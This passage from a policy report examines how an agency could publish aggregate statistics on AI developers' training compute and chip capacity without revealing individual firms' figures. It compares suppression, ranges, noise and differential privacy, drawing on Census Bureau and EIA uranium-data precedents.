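An agency could publish the number of models trained with more than 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP instead of amounts of compute. Only two or three known models exceed 10^26, and none exceeds 10^27. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes only two with estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. In a separate overview, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 and calls it the largest known training run.

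The record for the largest known training run is probably out of date. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the 10^27 threshold, already cited Grok 4 as the largest in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute doubles every 5.2 months. If that trend continued, the largest run passed 10^27 by early 2026. Either growth has slowed, or a developer has crossed the threshold and outsiders cannot confirm it. An official count would settle which.

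But a low count can reveal a lot about individual firms. Suppose that in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, an agency had reported that one firm's largest training run was above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data to cross that threshold, so readers would have known that the firm was xAI. They would also have learned that every other respondent's largest run was below 10^26 FLOP. A count of zero would reveal the same about every respondent.

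The agency should therefore publish an exact count only when at least three developers have crossed the threshold, and otherwise print "fewer than three". It has to count developers for this test even if the published figure counts models, because one company can train several models, as xAI did with Grok-3 and Grok 4.

The agency also needs a rule for models built on other models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If the agency counted each variant separately, its figure could jump without any new large training run.

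Counts become safer to publish as more developers cross a threshold, but they also become less informative about the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, including more than 100 above 10^27. An agency could start by publishing a count above 10^26 and add one above 10^27 once three developers had passed that threshold. The published counts would always lag somewhat behind the largest run, whose size is the figure its developer most wants to keep confidential.

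### Ranges and growth indexes

An agency can publish a range instead of withholding a total that fails the tests. EPA does this for the national production volumes of many industrial chemicals, reporting, for example, 1 million to 20 million pounds. In the earlier invented industry, where the leader had 80 of the 100 units, the second-largest firm could subtract its own 12 from the total and learn that the leader had at most 88. If the agency published only "50 to 200", the firm could learn only that the leader had at most 188.

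EPA's example range is too wide for a fast-growing industry. Its upper end is 20 times its lower end, so a total that tripled every year could stay inside a range that wide for more than two years. Ranges that double at each step would be more useful. The five developers' total would fall between 4 million and 8 million H100-equivalents. If the next year's range were 16 million to 32 million, readers would know that capacity had grown between two- and eightfold, which would rule out a stall but not distinguish a boom from ordinary growth.

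The agency can instead publish a growth index, which sets the first year at 100 and states later totals relative to it. Readers then see the exact growth rate but not the level. The growth rate can be useful on its own. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Readers can see this slowdown without knowing how many chips anyone bought.

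Rivals can't subtract their own figures from an index unless they know the total for some year, but with a good estimate for one year they can calculate the totals for all the others. An index also gives little protection to a dominant firm. If the leader in the invented industry grew from 80 units to 160 and nobody else grew, the index would rise from 100 to 180, and rivals could easily guess that the leader's growth was the cause.

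Neither method shows how compute is spread among developers. EIA shows the spread of uranium prices without ranking firms. It sorts by price all the uranium that US reactor owners bought in 2025 and divides it into eight equal quantities. The cheapest eighth cost an average of $33.55 a pound and the most expensive $93.17.

An AI agency could similarly sort the year's training operations by the size of the run they belonged to, divide them into four equal parts, and publish the average run size in each. Readers would see whether compute was going into a few very large runs or many medium ones. The lower parts would probably mix work from several developers, but the top part might come from a single run, so the agency would still have to test each part before publishing its average.

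### Averages over several years, and delayed release

EPA's regulations also suggest multi-year averages, which work well when output is steady because no single year makes up most of the total. AI capacity grows too fast for them to work well. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. The three-year average is 744,000, but the last year makes up 78 percent of the sum, so anyone with rough figures for the first two years could use the average to work out the third quite accurately.

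Overlapping averages are worse for confidentiality. If the agency published a new three-year average every year, a reader could multiply the change in the average by three to get the difference between the newest year's figure and the figure for the year that dropped out. After three years of rapid growth, the dropped figure would be so small by comparison that this difference would nearly equal the newest figure. Averages also hide the turning points that readers most want to see. If OpenAI added no capacity in 2026, its three-year average would still rise by 73 percent.

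Delay suits AI much better, because rapid growth soon makes old figures less sensitive. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2023 was 6 percent of its capacity two years later. Even an ordinary publishing schedule provides some protection. EIA published its end-of-2025 uranium inventories in July 2026. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the compute used for frontier training more than doubles in that time.

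A two-year delay would make a detailed table much less useful to rivals, and researchers could still use it to check their estimates, but the table would not help a legislator who wanted to know what was happening now. The delay also would not end the legal protection of the data. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's confidentiality pledge for its uranium marketing survey has no expiry date, and an AI agency that gave a similar pledge would need each developer's consent to publish its old figure. The agency could instead write an expiry date into the pledge before it collected any data, but developers might then be less willing to answer candidly.

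It is probably best to publish a total promptly, with a few groups and counts that are safe to disclose, and add more detail later if the developers agree.

### A specimen table

The ten developers below and all their figures are invented. Capacity is in thousands of H100-equivalents, and the largest training run is in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Capacity | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
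| A | 2,000 | 150 |
| B | 1,600 | 90 |
| C | 1,300 | 60 |
| D | 900 | 40 |
| E | 600 | 25 |
| F | 400 | 12 |
| G | 200 | 8 |
| H | 60 | 5 |
| I | 12 | 2 |
| J | 8 | 1 |

The agency requires at least three unrelated developers in each cell and applies the p-percent rule with p set to 15. It would keep the table above and the "True value" column below confidential.

| Cell | True value | Published as | Reason |
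|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 7,080 | 7,080 | Passes: the eight smallest have 174% of A's capacity |
| Three largest | 4,900 | 4,900 | Passes: C has 65% of A's capacity |
| Next three | 1,900 | W | Passes alone, but would reveal the four smallest by subtraction |
| Four smallest | 280 | 100–500 | Exact value fails: I and J have 20 together, and protecting G takes 30 |
| Largest capacity | 2,000 | W | Fails: it is A's own filing |
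| Median capacity | 500 | W | Fails: E and F could each calculate the other's figure |
| Developers with a run above 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 6 | Passes: at least three developers |
| Developers with a run above 10^27 FLOP | 1 | Fewer than three | Exact value fails: readers could probably identify A |

The group of the four smallest developers has more than the minimum number of firms, but it still fails because G is much larger than the other three. Publishing a range solves this only because the agency also withholds the figure for the next three developers.

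Ranking the firms gives readers information that the p-percent rule does not account for. B can subtract its own 1,600 from the 4,900 and learn that A and C have 3,300 together. Because C is in the top group, it must be at least as large as the average of the seven smaller developers, which is 311. A can therefore have no more than 2,989, which is 49 percent above its true figure, compared with 65 percent without the ranking. If the agency had also published the 1,900 for the next three, B could have raised the minimum for C to 633 and lowered the limit for A to 2,667, which is 33 percent too high. All these margins are above 15 percent, but an agency that ranks firms should include the ranking in its test, because each extra group can narrow the margins further.

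## Working out a firm's figure from published tables, and adding noise to prevent it

The p-percent rule guards against a rival that knows only a published total and its own figure. Real rivals can also compare tables from different dates and agencies, and they usually already know something about one another. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) points out that when agencies withhold cells, they assume a weak attacker who can add and subtract published figures but has no outside data.

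### Subtracting one table from another

A number withheld from the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, an annual count of jobs by county and industry, can sometimes be worked out by subtraction. *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Autauga County, Alabama. In 2010 the bureau reported 33 workers there in agriculture, forestry and fishing, including 27 in forestry and logging. It withheld the number in support services, the only other branch listed, and gave a range of 0 to 19 instead. Subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. Because the bureau had altered both published figures by up to 2 percent, the true number could be 5, 6 or 7.

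Readers can also subtract published quarters from an annual total to learn about the withheld ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes wages by industry in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality* (Holan, Toth and colleagues, 2008) reproduces a table in which BLS withheld one industry's wages for the second and fourth quarters. BLS published the other two quarters and the annual total of $204,177, so the withheld quarters must add up to $100,937. A reader who assumed that wages change little within a year would guess about $50,000 for each.

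When a firm joins or leaves a survey, readers can compare the totals before and after. In an industry with steady output, most of the change would be that firm's own figure. In AI, the other firms' rapid growth hides it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 4.5 million a year later. If a firm with 200,000 had joined a survey of the three during that year, readers could not have picked out its figure from the change in the total.

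Revisions are more dangerous because both totals refer to the same date. If a sixth developer files late and the agency corrects its total from 6,127 to 6,327 (in thousands), the difference of 200 is the late filer's capacity. The agency should hold the correction until it can combine it with corrections from at least two other firms, and should test the change as if it were a separate cell.

### Filling in withheld figures by computer

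Economists have spent years estimating the figures withheld from County Business Patterns because they need complete data. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, filled in every job count the Census Bureau had withheld for 2002, about two-thirds of the data set. They first narrowed the range for each missing number as far as the published sums allowed, then adjusted their estimates until millions of sums were correct.

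Eckert and colleagues did the same for 1975 to 2016 with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of sums and limits. Each withheld count had to lie within the bureau's published range. County counts had to add up to state counts, state counts to national ones, and counts for detailed industries to those for broader ones. Of the solutions that met these conditions, the program selected the one closest to the midpoints of the ranges. A computing cluster at Yale could process every year's data in a day.

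An agency can run a similar program to audit its own tables, so this attack should rarely surprise a careful agency. Eckert and colleagues also stress that their estimates are consistent with one another but may not match the true figures. They could not check because they had no access to the withheld numbers.

Holan and colleagues were able to estimate the withheld figures in 11 public data sets from the BLS wage census, each covering several industries, by combining the published sums with each industry's trend over time. BLS staff then compared the estimates with the true values inside the agency.

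| Data sets | Accuracy of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 3 of 11 | All within 5% of the true figure |
| 6 of 11 | At least a fifth within 1% |
| 9 of 11 | At least half within 10% |
| Worst of the 11 | None within 5%, a tenth within 10% |

Each run took a few minutes on a 2008 laptop. The method did worst where BLS had withheld two industries' figures for the last two years, including the annual totals, because the program had to forecast them from little data.

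Estimates of this kind appear much less accurate across whole data sets. *Measurement error in US regional economic data* (Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge, 2022) compared data sets with filled-in cells against complete federal records. Statistical relationships in fairly broad filled-in data came out about 31 percent too weak, or 50 percent when the data followed places over time. Results from more detailed data were generally unreliable.

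These findings are compatible because an economist needs thousands of estimates to be right on average, whereas a firm is harmed if a rival gets one cell right. The rival would not know for certain which estimates were accurate. Holan and colleagues' method does give a 95 percent range for each estimate, and those ranges always contained the true value, but some were too wide to be much use. For one of the two missing quarters above, the range was about $19,000 to $75,000.

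Even for this imperfect protection, BLS has to withhold about 60 percent of the 3.6 million figures in the wage census, according to Webb and colleagues. They also describe a weakness that no single agency can fix. The states own the data they collect and can publish their own tables, so one state's release, combined with the BLS tables, could expose figures withheld for another state. AI statistics could have the same problem. If a federal agency published a national total and California published one for developers based there, anyone could subtract to get the total for the rest of the country, which might cover only one or two firms.

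### What rivals already know about AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so suppliers know much of it from their contracts with the two companies. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, two-fifths of Anthropic's total. Google owns DeepMind and supplies Anthropic, so it knows DeepMind's figure exactly and part of Anthropic's.

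Outsiders can also learn about a firm's spending from what its suppliers tell investors. CoreWeave reported that two customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer exceeded 10 percent. Epoch AI takes the two to be Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also had a large contract with CoreWeave. Although CoreWeave published no figure for Meta, Epoch AI could conclude from the 10 percent limit that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year there.

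To see how much an official total would add to this, suppose that Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are correct and that an agency publishes their sum, 6,127 thousand H100-equivalents. To work out Google DeepMind's share, OpenAI first subtracts its own 1,743 thousand, which leaves 4,384 thousand for Google DeepMind and the other three developers.

Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to between 1,999 and 4,055. If OpenAI treated these as hard limits, it could work out that DeepMind had between 329 and 2,385. Epoch AI's estimates already put DeepMind between 1,008 and 2,549, so the total lowers the upper limit by 164 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

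A good statistician could narrow the range for DeepMind further than the hard limits do, because the three other estimates are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If the errors were independent and roughly followed a bell curve, knowing the total would narrow the range by about a third. DeepMind's figure would still be uncertain by about 500 in either direction, or nearly a third of its value.

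The total becomes more revealing as OpenAI learns more about the other three.

| What OpenAI knows | Range for Google DeepMind |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ranges, no official total | 1,008–2,549 |
| Epoch AI's ranges and the total | 1,008–2,385 |
| The total, plus exact figures for Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 1,008–1,973 |
| The total, plus all three others to within 5% | 1,443–1,723 |
| The total, plus exact figures for all three others | 1,583 |

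So DeepMind's figure is protected because OpenAI doesn't know enough about the other firms. If OpenAI knew the combined capacity of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to within about 8 percent, it could estimate DeepMind's to within 15 percent. An agency using the p-percent rule would not detect this, because the rule doesn't account for outside knowledge. Before every release, the agency could draw up a table like this one for each developer, using the best public estimates and asking firms what their suppliers know.

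A total would also reveal more about individual firms where outside estimates are poor, as they are for training compute. Suppose a rival believes that another firm used between 10 and 1,000 units in a year. If the industry total is 300 and the rival used 100, the other firm could have used at most 200, which eliminates about four-fifths of the range. But these are also the cases where the public would learn the most from a total.

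### Multiplying each firm's figure by a random number

An agency can make estimates of a firm's figure obtained by subtraction less accurate by altering the figures slightly before adding them up. The Census Bureau began doing this in County Business Patterns in 2007, with a method called EZS noise, after Evans, Zayatz and Slanta. The bureau multiplies each business's employment by a random number slightly above or below 1, then builds its tables from the altered figures, according to *A new threat to economic data*, by a former Census Bureau economist now at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization.

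The table applies the method to the five developers, using multipliers 8 to 12 percent above or below 1. The range and the multipliers drawn from it are invented.

| Developer | True figure | Multiplier | Altered figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1.09 | 1,900 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 0.91 | 1,441 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 1.10 | 1,309 |
| Meta | 996 | 0.90 | 896 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 1.08 | 664 |
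| Total | 6,127 | | 6,210 |

The published total would be only 1.4 percent too high, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. But if each direction is equally likely, all five firms' multipliers would go the same way one time in 16, and the total would then be off by about 10 percent.

Noise is more useful for small groups. The subtotal for the two developers that rent their capacity fails every threshold rule. With noise, the agency would publish 3,209 instead of 2,933. OpenAI would subtract its own 1,743 and get 1,466 for Anthropic, which is 23 percent too high. Even if OpenAI knew the range of the multipliers, it could conclude only that Anthropic had between about 1,120 and 1,900. The subtotal for owners would be 3,001, and the two subtotals would still add up to the published total, so complementary suppression would be unnecessary.

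The noise makes the renters' subtotal 9 percent too high, and readers would not know the direction of the error. Errors in the real data have mostly been smaller. From 2007 to 2016, according to Eckert and colleagues, roughly 60 percent of the county figures had less than 2 percent noise and another 10 percent had between 2 and 5 percent. The bureau withheld figures with more noise than that until 2015, when it began publishing them with a warning flag.

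Noise can create false changes from one year to the next in a published series. If OpenAI's multiplier were 1.09 one year and 0.91 the next, its altered figure would fall by 17 percent even if its capacity had not changed. Kinyon notes that the noise for large respondents must therefore usually keep the same direction over time. He also raises the objection that users of government data want to see "real" figures. Noise that cancels well for one item, such as capacity, might not cancel for another, such as electricity.

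Privacy researchers, by contrast, object that the method may protect too little. Webb and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that EZS noise gave small cells too little protection and distorted large totals. Large totals can be distorted despite EIG's argument that noise cancels out in any statistic covering many businesses, because the cancellation depends on the businesses being of similar size. If one firm makes up 80 percent of a total, its multiplier distorts the total almost as much as it distorts the firm's own figure, however many small firms the total includes.

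### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one respondent. Imagine two sets of filings, D and D′, that are identical except for one firm's answers. An agency's method M, which includes a random element, satisfies differential privacy if for every set S of possible results

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Smaller values of the privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), give stronger protection. With ε at 1, no firm can make any result more than about 2.7 times as likely by changing its answers. A rival who sees the result therefore learns little about what any one firm reported. This holds whatever else the rival knows, which is the main advantage over the p-percent rule and EZS noise. The agency can also publish its formula without weakening the protection.

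The usual way to achieve this for a single number is the Laplace mechanism. The agency works out the result's sensitivity, which is the most that one firm's answers could change it, and divides that by ε to get the scale of the noise. It then draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with that scale, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds the number to the result. The average size of the noise equals the scale, and about one draw in 20 is more than three times that size.

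Suppose an agency wants to publish the average size of firms' largest training runs. It takes the base-10 logarithm of each figure, so that one very large run does not dominate the average, and assumes all the runs lie between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. The logarithms then span a range of 4, so one firm could change their mean by at most 4 divided by the number of firms. The table shows the result for ε = 1.

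| Firms | Noise scale, in log units | Typical error | Error exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 16 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 10% | 32% |

Frontier training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the average grew 4.5-fold and the agency drew new noise each year, the published figures for ten firms would show a decline about 18 percent of the time. With 100 firms, this would almost never happen.

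A series is harder still, because privacy losses add up across releases. To keep ε at 1 over five annual releases, the agency would have to use 0.2 for each. The noise scale for ten firms would then be 2, which corresponds to a factor of 100. Setting ε at 10 for each release instead would cut the typical error for ten firms to 10 percent. But one firm's answers could then make a result up to 22,000 times as likely, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak.

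### Why large firms strain the method

Noise is a bigger problem for totals than for averages of logarithms. To calculate a total's sensitivity, the agency has to cap the size of any firm's figure. With a cap of 3 million H100-equivalents and ε at 1, the noise scale would be 3 million, half the five developers' total. A cap of 1 million would reduce the noise but count OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at only 1 million each. The total would then be a quarter too low before the agency added any noise.

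Business data usually have this problem, since a few very large firms often make up most of a total. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, calculated how much noise ordinary differential privacy would add to sums over 1,000 records with a few extreme values. In every case they considered, the noise was orders of magnitude larger than the expected sum.

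Their remedy gives larger firms weaker protection, set by a published formula. The agency chooses a threshold, splits any larger filing into pieces no bigger than that, and adds only enough noise to hide one piece. They use a variant of differential privacy with bell-curve noise. If a firm with one piece has a privacy loss of ρ (rho), a firm with k pieces has a loss of k² × ρ. In their example, the threshold is 50 employees, so a firm with 150 employees has three pieces and nine times the privacy loss of a firm with one piece.

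The method adds noise with a standard deviation of 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the total, when applied to the five developers with a threshold of 500,000 and ρ at 0.5. Without splitting, a cap of 3 million and the same ρ would make the standard deviation six times as large.

| Developer | Pieces | Privacy loss | Noise as share of firm's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 8 | 29% |
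| Google DeepMind | 4 | 8 | 32% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4.5 | 42% |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 2 | 81% |

The last column shows how well each firm would be protected from a rival that somehow knew every other firm's figure. Such a rival could calculate OpenAI's capacity exactly from an unaltered total, but its estimate from the noisy total would have a standard error of 29 percent. Readers could still easily see the industry's capacity triple or quadruple. The agency could publish the formula, but it would have to keep each firm's privacy loss secret because the number of pieces indicates the firm's size.

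Seeman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, a federal cattle survey and synthetic County Business Patterns records supplied by the Census Bureau. They report that small increases in privacy loss made the statistics much more accurate. A later paper, *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024), extends the method so that privacy loss grows more slowly with firm size.

Webb and colleagues object that an agency would find it awkward to tell its largest respondents that they get strictly weaker guarantees. They also think the standard definition of differential privacy protects the wrong information. It hides whether a firm is in the data, but the existence of a business like Disneyland is already public knowledge. A business mainly wants to stop rivals from estimating its figures too precisely.

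Webb and colleagues therefore prefer to protect each figure within a band that grows with the square root of the figure. One of their settings would give an ice-cream shop with 3 employees a band of 1.5 to 5, and Disneyland, which reports about 36,000 employees, a band of about 190 either side, or half a percent. A band of 10 percent either side for every firm, similar to the p-percent rule, works badly at both sizes. The shop's band would run from 2.7 to 3.3, which reveals the exact number of employees. Disneyland's would be 3,600 either side, which hides far more than the company itself does by rounding to the nearest thousand.

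This would matter less for frontier developers, whose sizes are fairly similar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has only 2.8 times SpaceXAI's capacity, so a square-root rule that gave OpenAI a band of plus or minus 10 percent would give SpaceXAI one of about 17 percent. It would matter more if the survey also covered small AI companies with a few hundred chips.

### The US ban on noise

The Census Bureau is no longer allowed to use any of these methods in its own statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bars the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from adding noise to any statistical product. The two agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening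 would make the statistics much less accurate or usable.

The dispute over adding noise began with data about people, not businesses. The Census Bureau used differential privacy for some 2020 census data under John Abowd, then its chief scientist. Officials argued that faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Early tests alarmed many data users, who worried about how the method would affect the drawing of electoral districts.

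The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the ban on the grounds that noise had made people doubt the accuracy of official figures. It concedes that coarsening and withholding can reduce how much data is published, especially for small places and groups. EIG's author, who spent nearly 17 years at the bureau, also wants more precise data but expects the ban to produce less data overall. A county with a handful of breweries, for example, might lose its brewery figures. Brookings' *What's the noise* adds that noise has become more important as computing power and AI have made it easier to reconstruct confidential information from public tables.

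The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that audience members at a statistics conference in August also complained that the department had bypassed public comment and expert review. Bureau leaders told the same audience that no data products would end, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). But they also conceded that the bureau would be unable to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Both statements can be true if the bureau keeps its tables but publishes fewer cells in them.

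The Census Bureau says the order will not change most of its economic indicators, which already rely on withholding. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to withholding, and the bureau is still looking for an alternative for County Business Patterns. BEA has also begun to carry out the order, according to APDU (2026), an association of data users. The Census Bureau had been preparing to use provably private methods for business data, with demonstration tables and webinars, but its page about that work, *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy*, now carries a notice that the information is out of date. The bureau's plan to add noise to the 2026 Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey presumably cannot go ahead either.

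The ban would do little harm to a national total of AI compute. If the Census Bureau rounded 6,127 to the nearest 500, it would publish 6,000, and a rival would know only that the true total lay between 5,750 and 6,250. That uncertainty of about 4 percent is comparable to that from EZS noise, and readers would know the largest possible error. The ban would matter more for a breakdown, such as the subtotal for two renters, because rounding coarse enough to protect either firm could make the figure of little use.

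The order does not cover EIA, which belongs to the Department of Energy. It also does not cover BIS, but BIS is part of Commerce and might hesitate to use a method that the department calls inconsistent with its policies. Even at the Census Bureau, outside researchers who work with confidential records in a federal research data center may still use noise, provided they state that their views are their own. If the bureau ever collected figures on AI compute, these researchers could publish a breakdown with added noise that the bureau itself could not.

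## What agencies do when an industry has too few firms

Grouping, rounding and adding noise all protect a firm's data better when the statistic covers several other firms. The US has often had too few uranium producers for these methods to work well. EIA has at various times rounded their output figures, merged them, withheld them and finally published them by facility, so the series shows the drawbacks of each choice.

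### Rounding and withholding uranium output

EIA reports how many pounds of uranium concentrate the United States produces each quarter. Three plants were producing it at the end of 2002, and only two a year later. If there are only two owners, each can subtract its own output from an exact total to find the other's, so EIA rounded the totals. It rounded to the nearest 100,000 pounds for the last quarter of 2002, and to the nearest 200,000 for every quarter of 2003 and three quarters of 2004, according to a note in EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report 3rd Quarter 2016* (2016).

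Rounding this coarse hid changes in the industry as well as the figures of individual firms. The published figures for 2003 were, in order, 400,000, 600,000, 400,000 and 600,000. Each apparent increase of 50 percent could have been as small as a rise from 499,000 to 501,000 or as large as one from 300,000 to 700,000.

For 2004, EIA also published exact figures for the annual total (2,282,406 pounds) and the third quarter (588,738 pounds). A reader can subtract the second from the first to find that the three quarters it rounded actually totaled 1,693,668 pounds. That is more than the rounded figures imply, but it doesn't narrow the possible range for any single quarter.

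EIA's exact totals for uranium production resumed in 2005, but it withholds the output of uranium mills for every year from 2010 to 2021. At the end of each of those years, at most one mill was operating. EIA also withholds the output of the other plants, which dissolve uranium underground and pump it up, because subtracting it from the total would reveal the mill's output. In effect, EIA merged the two categories and published their sum.

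U.S. uranium output then fell from 4.9 million pounds in 2014 to 174,000 pounds in 2019, and even the merged total could have revealed individual companies' figures. EIA withheld that total from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021, according to a note in its *U.S. uranium production in 2024 was highest in six years* (2025).

The Deep Dive's *US Uranium Production Hits All Time Low*, an article on a Canadian investment site, quotes EIA's explanation that publishing the figure would risk "violating protections that the EIA has committed to provide". The site estimated production at 4,219 pounds from two producers' published results, but left out a Utah mill that was also running. World Nuclear News' *US uranium producers begin preparations* (2022) instead attributed the gap to output that had not reached EIA's reporting threshold. That looks like a misunderstanding, because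 even a tiny total can pass EIA's tests. An agency that leaves a blank should explain it in the table, or readers will take the blank as information about the industry.

Later figures partly revealed what EIA had withheld. EIA reported 5,297 pounds for the third quarter of 2021, 9,978 for the fourth and 20,633 for the whole year, which leaves 5,358 for the two withheld quarters together. Nobody can split that sum exactly without inside knowledge, but a producer could subtract its own output for the half-year and learn what the others had made. For 2020, EIA also withheld the annual total, which prevents the same calculation.

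### Making production public

EIA began looking for a solution before it had to withhold the national total. In February 2020, Leckey (2020), then EIA's director of statistical methods, drafted a letter asking producers how they would feel about weaker confidentiality protection or none. Leckey explained that EIA was already withholding most of the detailed data because so few firms reported.

Five of six respondents had no objection to the change, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). All five worked for publicly traded companies that already filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The sixth, who worked for a private company, objected that a shrinking industry still has competitors. When EIA asked for public comments, it received two in favor of the change.

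It went ahead. In EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2021), the agency announced that it would treat production as public and could release it by company. It gave several reasons:

- Firms had closed or merged, so EIA had to withhold all of its state and regional data.
- Withholding most of what it collected undermined the usefulness of the survey.
- Most of the respondents it had interviewed didn't mind if informed readers worked out their figures.
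- The main reason they gave was that the information was already public.

The change was narrow. Other answers on the same forms, such as employment, drilling and spending, kept some protection. EIA also still withholds most of the figures it had withheld under the earlier promise, including mill output for 2010 to 2021 and the national total for 2020 in its annual table.

EIA has been less consistent since. The annual table also withholds mill output for 2024, but EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report 4th Quarter 2024* lists 157,525 pounds from the White Mesa mill in Utah, the only mill that produced that year. This did no harm because the figure was already public, but it would have disclosed the mill's output if the figure had been confidential.

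### What the p-percent rule would have done

EIA now publishes each facility's output, so outsiders can run the tests that an agency normally runs in secret. In EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report First-Quarter 2026* (2026), White Mesa produced 788,404 of the country's 1,039,075 pounds, or 76 percent. Its owner, Energy Fuels, would be the firm most in need of protection.

The second-largest producer, enCore, made 97,022 pounds. It could subtract that from the total and estimate Energy Fuels' output at 942,053 pounds, which is 19.5 percent too high because it includes the 153,649 pounds that the other four owners made. EIA could therefore have published the total with p at 10 or 15, but not at 20.

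The table repeats the test for five quarters, after adding together facilities that have the same owner.

| Quarter | Largest owner | Its share of output | Remaining firms' output as share of the largest owner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Energy Fuels | 48% | 52.7% |
| Q2 2025 | Energy Fuels | 38% | 64.7% |
| Q3 2025 | enCore | 63% | 14.5% |
| Q4 2025 | Energy Fuels | 66% | 31.5% |
| Q1 2026 | Energy Fuels | 76% | 19.5% |

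With p at 15, EIA would have had to withhold the total for the third quarter of 2025, when White Mesa produced nothing. With p at 20, it would also have had to withhold the total for the first quarter of 2026, although output had barely changed from the quarter before. Protection was weakest in the third quarter of 2025, even though the largest producer was more dominant in another quarter, because the second-largest producer had a bigger share of the total to subtract and could have estimated the leader's output more closely.

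Adding facilities together by owner made little difference in these quarters, but it would have changed the result in the last quarter of 2022. EIA's *Domestic Uranium Production Report Fourth-Quarter 2023* (2024) lists five producing facilities for that quarter. Energy Fuels owned two and produced 162,040 pounds, Cameco owned two and produced 12,579, and Strata owned one and produced 93. The three owners would have met a minimum of three, but Cameco could have worked out Energy Fuels' output to within 93 pounds, or less than 0.1%.

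State figures would be even harder to publish under the old rules. In the first quarter of 2026, Texas and Utah each had one producing facility. Wyoming had four, each with a different owner, but the two smallest together made only 13 percent as much as the largest, so Wyoming's total would fail the p-percent rule with p set at 15. If EIA published that total, readers could subtract it from the national total to get the combined output of Energy Fuels and enCore, and each of those firms could then subtract its own output to find the other's.

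By the second quarter of 2026, output had reached 1,087,504 pounds from six facilities, according to EIA. The industry has recovered from the collapse that led EIA to open the data, but the published series would probably still have gaps if the data were confidential.

### Ending a survey

EIA took the opposite course with three of its surveys of petroleum sales. It suspended them in 2022, and its *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Marketing Program* (2024) proposed ending them permanently. Mergers had left fewer independent respondents, and EIA was withholding state figures more and more often. It concluded that the surveys no longer justified their cost, since it published the monthly figures two months late and the annual ones about 14 months late.

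The three surveys had 86, 182 and 2,700 respondents, but EIA had to divide their answers by state and product, so many cells had few contributors. An agency collecting reports from ten AI developers would have cells this small after splitting its total once or twice.

Ending the three surveys would save companies about 21,600 hours of form-filling a year, but it would hurt people who used the data. Five of the seven public comments expressed concern about losing the monthly sales surveys. NASEO's *Comments of the National Association of State Energy Officials* (2024) describes how state energy offices used the two monthly surveys to estimate how many days of fuel a state had left, and to justify recommending that a governor declare an emergency. NASEO asked EIA to fix the problems that had led to the suspension and keep collecting the data.

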